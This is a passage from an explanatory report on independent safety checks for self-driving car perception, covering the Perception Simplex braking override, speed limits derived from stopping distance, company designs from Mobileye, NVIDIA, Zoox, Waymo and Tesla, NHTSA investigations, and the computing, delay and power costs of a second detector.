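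The safety layer also withdraws once Apollo detects the obstacle, even if a collision follows. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two, so it leaves the choice to Apollo. This is reasonable for a deer, but it means the override corrects only missing detections. Uber's software in Tempe kept the woman on its object list until the collision. If her listed position was accurate enough to count as covering her, this algorithm would not have braked. A check on the planned path might have braked, but probably only in the last second or two, as she entered the car's lane.

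### How fast the car may drive

Braking helps only if the detector finds the obstacle early enough, so Bansal and colleagues also limit the car's speed. Let D be the distance available for stopping, v the speed, L the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The car covers vL during the delay and v²/2a while braking. At the highest safe speed, these add up to exactly the available distance:

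D = vL + v²/2a

Multiplying by 2a and moving everything to one side gives a quadratic equation:

v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0

Its positive solution is the speed limit:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The last term stands outside the root. It is a speed, while the terms under the root are squares of speeds.

D is the distance at which the detectability model guarantees detection, or the lidar's range in the current weather if that is shorter, minus a safety margin. For the simulated car and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, D is about 21.1 metres. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h.

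Both of those settings are favourable. The team's slowest measured run of the safety software took about 0.05 seconds, which lowers the limit only to 17.4 metres per second. But if the total delay, including the lidar scan and the build-up of brake pressure, were half a second, the limit would be 14.4 metres per second, or 52 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit would be about 47 km/h even with the original delay.

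A better lidar raises the car's safe speed more than faster software does. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, the simple rule given earlier guarantees detection of a half-metre obstacle at 71 metres. Braking at 7.5 m/s² after the half-second delay, the car could stop within that distance from about 105 km/h.

### The 2,400 simulated runs

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a simulator. A car drove towards another vehicle in its path, starting at one of eight speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and one of ten distances from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, which makes 2,400 runs:

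- In "mission only", Apollo drove with the safety layer switched off and no added fault.
- In "mission crash", Apollo failed at the start and the car braked at once, the best possible response for safety.
- In "fault injected", both layers worked, but the researchers removed the obstacle from the detections that Apollo sent to the safety layer.

They did not enforce the speed limit, so that they could compare results on both sides of it. In the runs that started below the limit of 17.71 metres per second, the fault-injected car had the same outcomes as the car that braked at once, so the missing detection made no difference. Those outcomes could still include collisions. From 15 metres per second, for example, a car needs 15 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 10 metres away however good its detector is.

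Above the limit, the fault-injected car crashed more often than the car that braked at once, though it still stopped safely in some runs. Sometimes the lidar beams happened to hit the obstacle from beyond the guaranteed distance, and sometimes Apollo had already slowed the car. In other runs the lidar detector reported an obstacle that wasn't there, and the early braking left more room to stop for the real one. The simulation had nothing behind the car, so this unnecessary braking could help without risking a rear-end collision.

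The runs confirm the calculation for one scenario, with a single kind of fault that the researchers inserted. They don't show how often a real network would miss an obstacle, or whether the lidar would detect an obstacle the network missed. In a separate run, without faults and with the obstacle in the next lane, the car did some extra braking but lost little speed. It started at 1 metre per second, so the run provides little evidence about the effect of ghosts at normal speeds.

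The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. At 17.71 metres per second, the car needs 2.4 seconds to stop. An oncoming vehicle at 10 metres per second would cover 24 metres in that time, more than the guaranteed distance. The safety layer would still brake for it, and a slower collision is usually less severe, but the speed limit would not ensure that the car stops in time.

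### When unnecessary braking causes a crash

Braking harder than necessary can endanger people behind the car, as two crashes in April 2024 show. Both involved Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's driving system, with a safety driver on board. According to Zoox's chronology, filed with NHTSA, the first car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from the left of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. NHTSA recorded minor injuries in both crashes.

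NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) points out that neither of the road users the cars reacted to was ahead of the car's front edge when the braking began. The letter adds that people behind the car cannot reasonably anticipate such braking. NHTSA asked Zoox to count every braking event harder than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). The override in the Perception Simplex simulations brakes at almost twice that rate.

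Zoox filed a recall of 258 driving systems in March 2025, after it had already updated the software. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), the recall covers hard braking when a motorcyclist approaches fast from behind, and when a cyclist is in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the car's light has turned green. Zoox had argued that neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, found that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users. Three of the collisions caused injuries.

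The filing attributes the braking to "Zoox ADS software", meaning the automated driving system as a whole, so the cases are not evidence that a second detector overrode the first. The cases also did not involve ghosts in the strict sense, because the cyclist and the motorcyclist were real and the error was braking hard for them. But a motorcyclist behind the car faces the same danger whether it brakes for a ghost or for a cyclist who is not in its way. Braking whenever any single detector reports an obstacle increases this risk but reduces the number of missed obstacles.

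### Gentler responses

The danger of braking unnecessarily depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7.5 m/s².

| Deceleration of the car in front | Distance it needs to stop | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s² | 13 m | 21 m |
| 4 m/s² | 24 m | 10 m |
| 2 m/s² | 48 m | 3 m |

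Gentle braking makes a rear-end collision much less likely, but it stops the car in time only if the obstacle is far enough away. If the obstacle is distant, the car can brake gently at first, then harder if the evidence for the obstacle grows. For example, if one detector reports an obstacle at 60 metres, two seconds of braking at 2 m/s² leave the car 36 metres from it, at a speed from which a hard stop takes under 7 metres. At ten comparisons a second, the car can compare the detectors' outputs 20 more times in those two seconds. If the obstacle is only 15 metres away, the car doesn't have time for this and must brake hard or risk hitting it.

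How long the car brakes for a false detection, or ghost, also matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores each ghost by how much speed the car would lose braking for it. In one recorded drive, a ghost that lasted 24 frames and required braking at only 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only three frames scored 9.5 m/s. The score is a good measure of disruption to the journey but a poorer guide to the risk of rear-end collisions, because a driver behind can adapt to long, gentle braking more easily than to a sudden stop.

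Steering can sometimes avoid a collision more gently than braking. In one case from the same analysis, a detector missed a vehicle ahead for 38 frames. To avoid it by braking, the car would have had to decelerate at 10 m/s² or more, which is not possible on most roads. A lane change with a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough. But a lane change is safe only if the next lane is free, and a simple safety layer may not be able to check that.

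*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the network's lane markings to choose a milder response. If only the safety layer detects an obstacle, the car brakes if the obstacle is in its own lane, releases the accelerator if it is in an adjacent lane, and ignores it if it is farther away. In ten simulated runs past an obstacle in the next lane that the network missed, the original Perception Simplex completed the route once and the new version seven times. Neither hit anything. The runs ended whenever the car came to a complete stop, and there was no other traffic, so they measure unnecessary stops but not the risk of being hit from behind.

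The change makes safety depend partly on the network again. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 20 per cent of the time, an uncorrected miss causes one 80 per cent of the time, and half of lane errors stop the safety layer from correcting a miss. If the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the chance of a crash is 20 per cent with the original design, 52 per cent with the new one and 84 per cent with no safety layer. The researchers exclude this case from their guarantee and treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test, one network produced both from the same images and lidar scans, so both could fail together.

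The safety layer can also send the missed obstacle to the planner, which computes a new path, and brake only if that path is unsafe too. In a different simulator, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane. It worked only when the car changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake.

When the detectors disagree about the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car can drop back. At 20 metres per second, increasing the gap from one second to two adds 20 metres of stopping room, and the car only has to slow slightly, so traffic behind can easily adjust.

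Remote help is too slow for an obstacle two seconds away, but it can assist a car that has already stopped. In June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed, and the emergency crew placed cones across two of the three lanes.

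## How companies have built it, and why some have not

Mobileye runs two complete perception systems separately, NVIDIA runs a classical safety program beside a neural network, and Zoox and Waymo check the path their main software has planned. Tesla drives on cameras alone. Most public information about these designs comes from the companies, which have a commercial interest in them. The companies rarely give enough detail to establish whether the second system would catch an obstacle that the first one missed.

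### Mobileye's two models of the scene

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this approach, in which each system builds a full model of the scene by itself, with the more common practice of fusing all the sensors' data into one model. In a car that combines the two systems, the camera system is the "backbone", and Mobileye adds the radar-lidar system to lengthen the average time between failures.

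Mobileye's claim that both channels sense "all elements of the environment" cannot be literally true, because neither radar nor lidar measures the colour of a traffic light. The company does not specify how much of each channel is learned, so the two may share gaps in their training examples.

Mobileye argues that keeping the channels separate lets engineers validate each one on far less driving data than a fused system would need, though this depends on the two channels failing independently.

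Two channels that disagree cannot produce a majority, so Mobileye treats the three sensor types as three systems for decisions such as whether to brake. The camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the lidar's result must match one of theirs, which amounts to a two-out-of-three vote.

Voting does not work for the shape of a lane, because three systems may produce three different curves. Mobileye therefore gives each system a different task. The primary system predicts where the lane runs, the guardian checks only whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes a separate prediction. If the guardian rejects the primary's prediction, the car uses the fallback's.

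If the primary follows an old painted line towards a barrier, the guardian rejects its prediction and the car takes the fallback's lane. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good prediction, the fallback's lane is still correct. An error in the fallback does no harm as long as the other two systems are working. So at least two systems must fail before the car follows a wrong lane. Mobileye's theorem about how rarely this happens assumes that the systems fail independently.

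In November 2024 Mobileye published a safety architecture with two requirements, described in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024). The mean time between failures must be at least as good as human statistics, and the system must eliminate "unreasonable risk". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add the second requirement because a car can have a good average and still take risks that no careful driver would take. The company supplying the system must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

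*Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a Driving Vision News summary of Mobileye's January 2025 presentation, distinguishes two kinds of error. Engineers have to eliminate errors that are easy to reproduce on a test track and pose an unreasonable risk, such as failing to respond to a baby lying on the road. The redundancy of the primary, guardian and fallback is meant for rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce. This division is sensible, but it relies on redundancy for the errors whose independence is hardest to measure.

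### NVIDIA's classical stack in the Mercedes CLA

The chip company NVIDIA supplies driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-designed stages, does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" runs alongside it. The CLA's system is Level 2, meaning the driver must supervise it. Soares writes in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that Mercedes plans the same pairing for an S-Class intended for robotaxi services. The S-Class design includes cameras, radar and lidar.

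NVIDIA's design, as announced, closely resembles the simplex design, but NVIDIA does not explain in its announcements where the safety stack gets its list of obstacles. If the safety stack runs its own detection on lidar or radar data, it can brake for a pedestrian that the network missed. If it takes the list from the same learned perception, it can still reject a path that would hit a car on the list, but neither stack can react to a pedestrian that the network missed.

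It is also unclear from the announcements which stack prevails when the two disagree. NVIDIA mentions "guardrails" and "fail-safe checks", which suggests the classical stack can restrict the network. The company also cites the CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but that rating covers the whole car and does not measure how often one stack corrected the other.

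### Zoox's collision checker

Zoox describes a collision-checking layer that evaluates the main system's planned path "using its own perception and algorithms" and decides whether to intervene. This resembles the design in the company's 2020 patent application. The checker overrides the main system if it finds the path unsafe.

Zoox's job advertisement *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* describes the team as working from raw sensor data and combining "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning" to detect obstacles along the intended path. Because the checker starts from raw data, it does not automatically inherit a miss in the main system, but the two can still fail together if they share sensors or training examples. The geometric algorithms are the best reason to expect the two to fail differently, but Zoox has not said whether those algorithms can trigger the brakes on their own.

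In August 2026 Zoox published the framework it uses to decide whether a software release is safe enough. The framework estimates how many miles the cars will drive per collision, injury and death by adding the risks from the software, the vehicle and the company's operations. The estimate must meet a target based on human driving. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox gives neither the exact target nor the fleet's current figure.

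The framework also does not report how often the checker intervenes or how often its interventions are correct. Zoox told Axios for *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* that it had driven about 3 million miles, so it could probably calculate both rates from its own records.

### Waymo's check on the planned path

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, but one network combines their data at an early stage. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), this network produces a single set of objects, along with learned numerical descriptions of the scene. A second network interprets camera images in unusual situations. Both networks feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A separate validation layer then checks the path.

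Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent", "AI-based" layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Zoox's checker has its own perception, but Waymo does not describe separate perception for its validation layer. According to the 2025 account, the decoder that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them, and the shared model's list of objects allows safety checks while the car drives. If the layer has no other source of information about objects, it can stop the car from steering into a pedestrian on the list but cannot find one that the fused network missed. Waymo may have further checks that it has not described.

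### What early fusion gains and loses

A network that fuses all the sensor data from the start does not produce separate lists of camera and lidar detections to compare. However, it can use evidence that is too weak to produce a detection from either sensor alone.

Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is at a certain spot are 1 to 100 before any measurement. A dim shape in the camera image alone raises the odds tenfold, to 1 to 10 (a probability of 9 per cent), and so does a faint radar echo alone. If each detector needs a probability of 30 per cent to report an object, neither reports the pedestrian, and a cross-check finds no disagreement. A fused network can combine the evidence. If the two sensors' errors are unrelated, the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent, and the network reports the pedestrian.

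Waymo says that when it trained its models, visibility was far better with all three sensor types than with one or more removed, but the article reporting this, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), gives no figures. Waymo also argues that its earlier collection of specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, became impossible to maintain. A few large models can learn from the data what matters, which engineers previously had to decide in advance.

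Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use end-to-end networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says it tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo is the market leader and is criticising its rivals' approach, and Axios notes that faster progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

Engineers could add separate camera and lidar outputs to a fused network, but an error in any shared part could affect both. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) makes this point about two methods that use the same camera. If a geometric mapping method starts from a network's depth estimates, the network cannot also serve as its backup. A company that wants both early fusion and an independent cross-check needs another channel that starts from the raw data.

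### What the companies mean by "independent"

| | Sensors each system uses | Learned parts | Where outputs meet | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Cameras in one channel, radar and lidar in the other | Not specified for each channel | Driving decisions, such as braking | The majority, or the fallback if the guardian rejects the primary |
| NVIDIA in the CLA | Not specified for each stack | The end-to-end network | Not specified | Not specified |
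| Zoox | Checker uses raw data from the car's sensors | Main system, and part of the checker | The planned path | The checker |
| Waymo | Main system fuses all three types; validation layer not specified | Both | The planned path | The validation layer |
| Tesla | Cameras only | The end-to-end network | No second channel | Not applicable |

Mobileye writes of "two independent perception sub-systems", and Zoox and Waymo also call their checks independent. The word refers to how engineers separated the systems. Statistical independence is a much stronger property, because it requires that a miss by one system not make a miss by the other more likely. Separate sensors and software make that more plausible but do not guarantee it. Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) accept in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that cameras and lidar share some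 causes of error, such as fog.

None of these companies has published data on joint failures, cases where both systems missed the same obstacle. Mobileye is best placed to collect this data because each of its channels produces a full model of the scene. The company plans to launch its own robotaxi service, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*, and could count joint failures in that fleet.

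### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and later turned it off in cars that already had it. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be the general solution.

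Musk has also argued that conflicting sensor data confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article from the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026). When radar and camera disagree, the car needs a rule for which one to follow. If it always follows the camera, the radar adds nothing, and if it follows the radar, it brakes when the radar detects something that isn't there.

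This argument becomes stronger as the cameras improve. Suppose that over some distance radar ghosts cause 1,000 disagreements and camera misses cause 100. When only the radar reports an obstacle, it is right 9 per cent of the time. If better training reduces the camera misses to one and the radar stays the same, the radar is right once in 1,001 disagreements, and a car that braked every time would brake unnecessarily 1,000 times to correct one miss.

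A second sensor type also brings the timing and calibration errors described earlier, and the car still needs excellent vision because only cameras can read signs and traffic lights. Tesla therefore has a reasonable case for putting its engineering effort into cameras.

Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its evaluation of unexpected deceleration in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This helps Tesla a little, but the finding concerns unnecessary braking and is not evidence about missed obstacles.

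The argument's weakness is that it relies on averages, while camera misses cluster in conditions such as glare and fog. On a foggy stretch with five camera misses and one radar ghost, the radar would be right in five of the six disagreements. A car could give the radar more weight there, provided it detected that its cameras were no longer reliable.

The argument also depends on how good the radar is. Musk once conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Electrek. Tesla later developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars. It then abandoned that radar too, 试驾备忘录 reports, because it judged that vision alone performed better overall. Tesla has not published a comparison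 that would let others check this.

### When the cameras cannot see

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now uses only cameras. Software is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of that software to an engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last investigative step before the agency decides.

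In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

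These findings are a serious problem for the camera-only argument, because a camera-only car must recognise when its cameras are failing. If fog limits the view to 30 metres, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within that distance from about 64 km/h. A car that slows down can therefore do without a sensor that works in fog, but only if it notices the fog. According to 试驾备忘录, version 15 of Tesla's FSD, released in November 2026, changes how the car controls its speed in bad weather. It is too new to have much of a safety record.

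The findings do not establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar could have detected a moving vehicle ahead, but many cars ignore radar detections of stationary ones, as described earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla that July, asks for evidence that bears on this question, including what role each sensor has played since 2020 and how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also demands all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, according to 试驾备忘录.

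The warning system that NHTSA is investigating also depends on a driver being able to take over. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal. A passenger without controls cannot act on a warning, so the car has to recognise poor visibility and slow down or stop. The agency's Cybercab inquiry is about how Tesla certified the vehicle and is separate from the visibility investigation.

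### A hazard that is not an obstacle

A car with several types of sensor can also fail to recognise dangerous conditions. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis after one drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026. The company told NHTSA in its recall report that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other event of this kind.

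Smoke is difficult to cross-check because the sensors can disagree about it even when all of them work properly. A lidar may detect the smoke as an obstacle, while radar waves pass through it and show a clear road. A camera may show only a grey area. If the car dismisses the lidar detection as false, it is right that the smoke is not solid, but it still drives into an emergency. Zoox has not published what each sensor detected, or whether the main system or the collision checker triggered the hard braking.

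The separate perception in Zoox's checker checks for collisions along the car's path. A road through smoke may contain nothing to hit, or it may contain firefighters whom the sensors detect only at the last moment. In both cases, the car needs to recognise that it should stay out. Waymo gives a similar example in which a vehicle is burning ahead and the lanes may be physically clear, but the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo assigns this judgement to the network that interprets camera images, and a classical detector that measures only occupied space cannot check it.

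NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to self-driving companies in July 2026 that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", as quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. He called the inability to detect and respond to them "a functional insufficiency". Zoox first strengthened the operating procedures that keep its cars away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July.

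## Costs in computing, power and delay

A second check on a car's perception can be a short test on part of an image, a complete classical detector or a second driving system. The short test takes a fraction of a millisecond on a processor the car already has, while a second driving system may need its own computer and hundreds of watts. For the two smaller checks, computing costs little compared with sensors, separate hardware and engineers' time.

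### A check on part of the image

The edge test that Akula and colleagues built on a golf cart is the kind of check that needs the least computing, because it examines only the part of the image around a radar detection. This region covers 4.3 per cent of the frame for an object 8 metres away and 1.3 per cent for one at 25 metres. On a laptop without a graphics processor, the edge detector took an average of 0.121 milliseconds per region, compared with 0.706 milliseconds for the whole frame.

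The time fell by a factor of only 5.8, much less than the area did. Very close objects fill up to 17 per cent of the frame, and each call to the edge detector probably has a fixed overhead. With six or more regions to check, it would be quicker to process the whole frame once and count the edges in each region. Either way, the test takes about a millisecond at most, and a camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds between frames.

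These timings cover only the edge detector. If the radar updates ten times a second, waiting for a third update adds 0.2 seconds, more than 1,600 times as long as the edge test takes.

### A complete classical detector

Bansal and colleagues report that Depth Clustering, the lidar method described earlier, processes 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a Jetson Xavier, a small embedded computer. At ten scans a second, the detector would use 40 per cent of that core's time.

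Current car chips have plenty of cores. *M100* (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with 24 general-purpose cores that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto designed for its own vehicles. Even if those cores were no faster than the Xavier's, the detector would use less than 2 per cent of their capacity. The M100 runs neural networks mainly on separate circuits built for large, regular calculations, so a classical detector on the general-purpose cores would take little computing capacity from the network, although the two would still share memory.

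Bansal and colleagues also timed the software in their simulations:

| Component | Average | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's segmentation network | 69 ms | 129 ms |
| Classical lidar detector | 7.3 ms | 38.4 ms |
| Comparison and braking decision | 0.4 ms | 9.8 ms |

The simulated lidar produced at most 11,520 points per scan, which helps explain why the classical detector averaged much less than 40 milliseconds. Its slowest run took five times as long as the average, and a safety calculation has to allow for slow runs.

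*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for car computers that reports the time within which 99.9 per cent of runs finish. One run in a thousand takes longer, which at ten frames a second happens about every 100 seconds, so the reported time is not a worst case.

### A second driving system

The largest current driving networks need far more computing. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available 10-billion-parameter network, on a powerful workstation graphics card. The network took 717 milliseconds per frame to process the camera images, write a short account of its reasoning and calculate a path.

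The team cut the delay to 151 milliseconds with little change in accuracy. Their version reuses work from earlier frames, drafts several words at a time, skips nearly identical steps in the path calculation and stores numbers less precisely.

If an obstacle appears just after the network starts processing a frame, the network has to finish that frame and process the next one before it can respond. The delay can therefore reach twice the processing time. At 20 metres per second, a car would travel 29 metres during that delay with the original network and 6 metres with the faster version.

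Smaller designs already run faster in cars. The network in *AUGUstus* (2026) takes 83 milliseconds per frame on a real vehicle, or 12 frames a second. Its developers switched off written explanations to reach that speed, because generating one of typical length took about 4.5 seconds.

A network's speed also depends on the chip. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the driving network UniAD at 7.9 frames a second on NVIDIA's Thor-U chip and 30 on Li Auto's M100. Li Auto has a commercial interest in that comparison.

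A car's computer may run out of memory before it runs out of processing time. Alpamayo needs about 31.6 gigabytes to generate six possible paths, and NVIDIA's Thor computer for cars has 64 gigabytes. A second network of the same size would leave almost no memory for other software. The compressed version of Alpamayo needs 18.3 gigabytes, so two networks of that size would fit.

Laboratory timings can also understate delays on the vehicle. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed five driving models in a laboratory and then on a vehicle with an identical graphics processor. Three ran more than 10 per cent slower on the vehicle, even with no other software running. With all the vehicle's usual software running, three missed a deadline of 1.2 seconds, mostly because of programs that displayed data on screens. A checker that shares a computer with the main network could slow that network in the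 same way, so engineers need to time the two together on the vehicle.

### How delay lowers the safe speed

The table shows how much these delays reduce the safe speed, using the formula given earlier with the simulated car's deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and stopping distance of 21.1 metres.

| Delay before braking | What could cause it | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | The value assumed in the simulation | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
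| 0.04 s | Depth Clustering on the Xavier | 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) |
| 0.10 s | One full turn of the lidar | 17.1 m/s (61 km/h) |
| 0.14 s | One turn, then Depth Clustering | 16.8 m/s (60 km/h) |
| 0.34 s | The same, plus two more scans to confirm the obstacle | 15.4 m/s (56 km/h) |

Bansal and colleagues assumed 0.01 seconds, only a quarter of the time they give for the detector alone, but each extra hundredth of a second lowers the limit by only about 0.07 metres per second.

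Waiting for data lowers the limit on speed more than processing the data does. If engineers halved the detector's run time in the last row, the limit would rise by about 0.1 metres per second. A lidar that turned twice as fast would raise it by 1 metre per second, because both the first scan and the confirmation would take half as long. The detector would then have only 50 milliseconds to process each scan, and would use its core 80 per cent of the time.

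A checker that runs in parallel with the main system does not delay normal driving, but one that has to approve every path before the car follows it adds its run time to the delay of every decision.

### Power and range

Peltonen (2026), in *From Smarter to Hungrier*, measured the power used by a small computer, a lidar, a stereo camera and two thermal cameras in a laboratory. Together they drew 85 watts when the computer was idle and 108 watts at 40 per cent processor load. The lidar drew 35 to 42 watts, slightly more than the computer. The computer was only reading and saving sensor data, with no neural network running, so a working self-driving computer would need more power.

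The computer drew only about 5 watts more at 40 per cent load than at idle, though this figure is rough because the readings moved in steps of 2.35 watts. Still, a classical detector that partly occupies one of the computer's 12 cores should add no more than that. If the car has no lidar, adding one would increase power use far more than running the software.

Complete driving computers draw much more:

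- NVIDIA (2025) gives 350 watts for the developer version of its Thor car computer, which performs up to 1,000 trillion operations a second (TOPS). Its predecessor, Orin, reached 254 TOPS. The company's reference design for driverless cars uses two Thor computers, according to NVIDIA's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles*.
- The label on Tesla's HW4 computer allows for 160 watts, as SemiAnalysis reports. It uses about twice as much power when idle as the older HW3.
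- Tesla's next chip, AI5, will average 150 to 250 watts on standard tasks, and volume production will begin in 2027, according to Notebookcheck.
- Peltonen cites industry estimates of 800 to 1,000 watts for the computing in a robotaxi.

Some of these figures are ratings and others are estimates, so the comparison is only rough. In October 2025, the benchmark that Shojaei and colleagues describe still had no standard way to measure power.

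A chip's rated number of operations a second is also a poor guide to its speed. In Mobileye's *Benchmark Comparison*, the company's own chip, rated at 34 trillion operations a second, classifies an image in 0.5 milliseconds, while NVIDIA's Orin, rated at 275 trillion, takes 0.64. Mobileye chose the test, but the result shows that a buyer has to time the actual software on the chip.

The effect on an electric car's range depends on speed, because a slow car takes longer to cover each kilometre and the computer runs throughout:

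range = E / (c + P/v)

E is the battery's energy, c is the energy the car uses per kilometre without the extra equipment, P is the extra power and v is the average speed. Without the extra equipment, a car with a 60 kWh battery has a range of 400 kilometres in the city, where it averages 25 km/h and uses 15 kWh per 100 kilometres. On the motorway, where it averages 110 km/h and uses 20 kWh per 100 kilometres, its range is 300 kilometres.

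| Extra equipment | Power | City range lost | Motorway range lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical detector on an existing computer | 5 W | 0.5 km | 0.1 km |
| One lidar | 40 W | 4 km | 0.5 km |
| Sensors and a small computer | 100 W | 10 km | 1.4 km |
| Second computer like NVIDIA's developer version | 350 W | 34 km | 5 km |
| Robotaxi-level computing | 1,000 W | 84 km | 13 km |

An extra 100 watts reduces an electric car's range by 2.6 per cent in the city and 0.5 per cent on the motorway. Peltonen estimates that 100 watts adds less than 1 per cent to the car's consumption and 1,000 watts about 5 per cent. Those estimates are about right at 100 km/h but much too low for slow city traffic, where many robotaxis work.

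For comparison, Peltonen cites an earlier study that put a car's audio system at 35 watts and its power steering at 400 watts. A private owner would hardly notice the classical detector's power use and might not notice the lidar's, but would clearly notice that of a second large computer in city driving.

### Separate processors

If the neural network and the classical detector run on one chip, a single hardware fault can stop both. A second processor removes that risk only if it has its own power supply and sensor connection, and a way to apply the brakes.

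Mobileye's systems use more hardware as the driver does less. Mobileye (2025) describes a basic system, for drivers who keep watching the road, with two chips on one board. The version that lets drivers look away adds radar, lidar and a second board with a third chip. If one part fails, the remaining hardware can bring the car to a safe stop at the side of the road. The second board has only one chip, so a backup does not have to duplicate the main computer. The driverless version has four chips.

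In 2022 Mobileye planned to process the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel on a single 176-TOPS chip, partly to avoid the power and cost of several chips. However, sharing a chip would make the two channels more likely to fail together.

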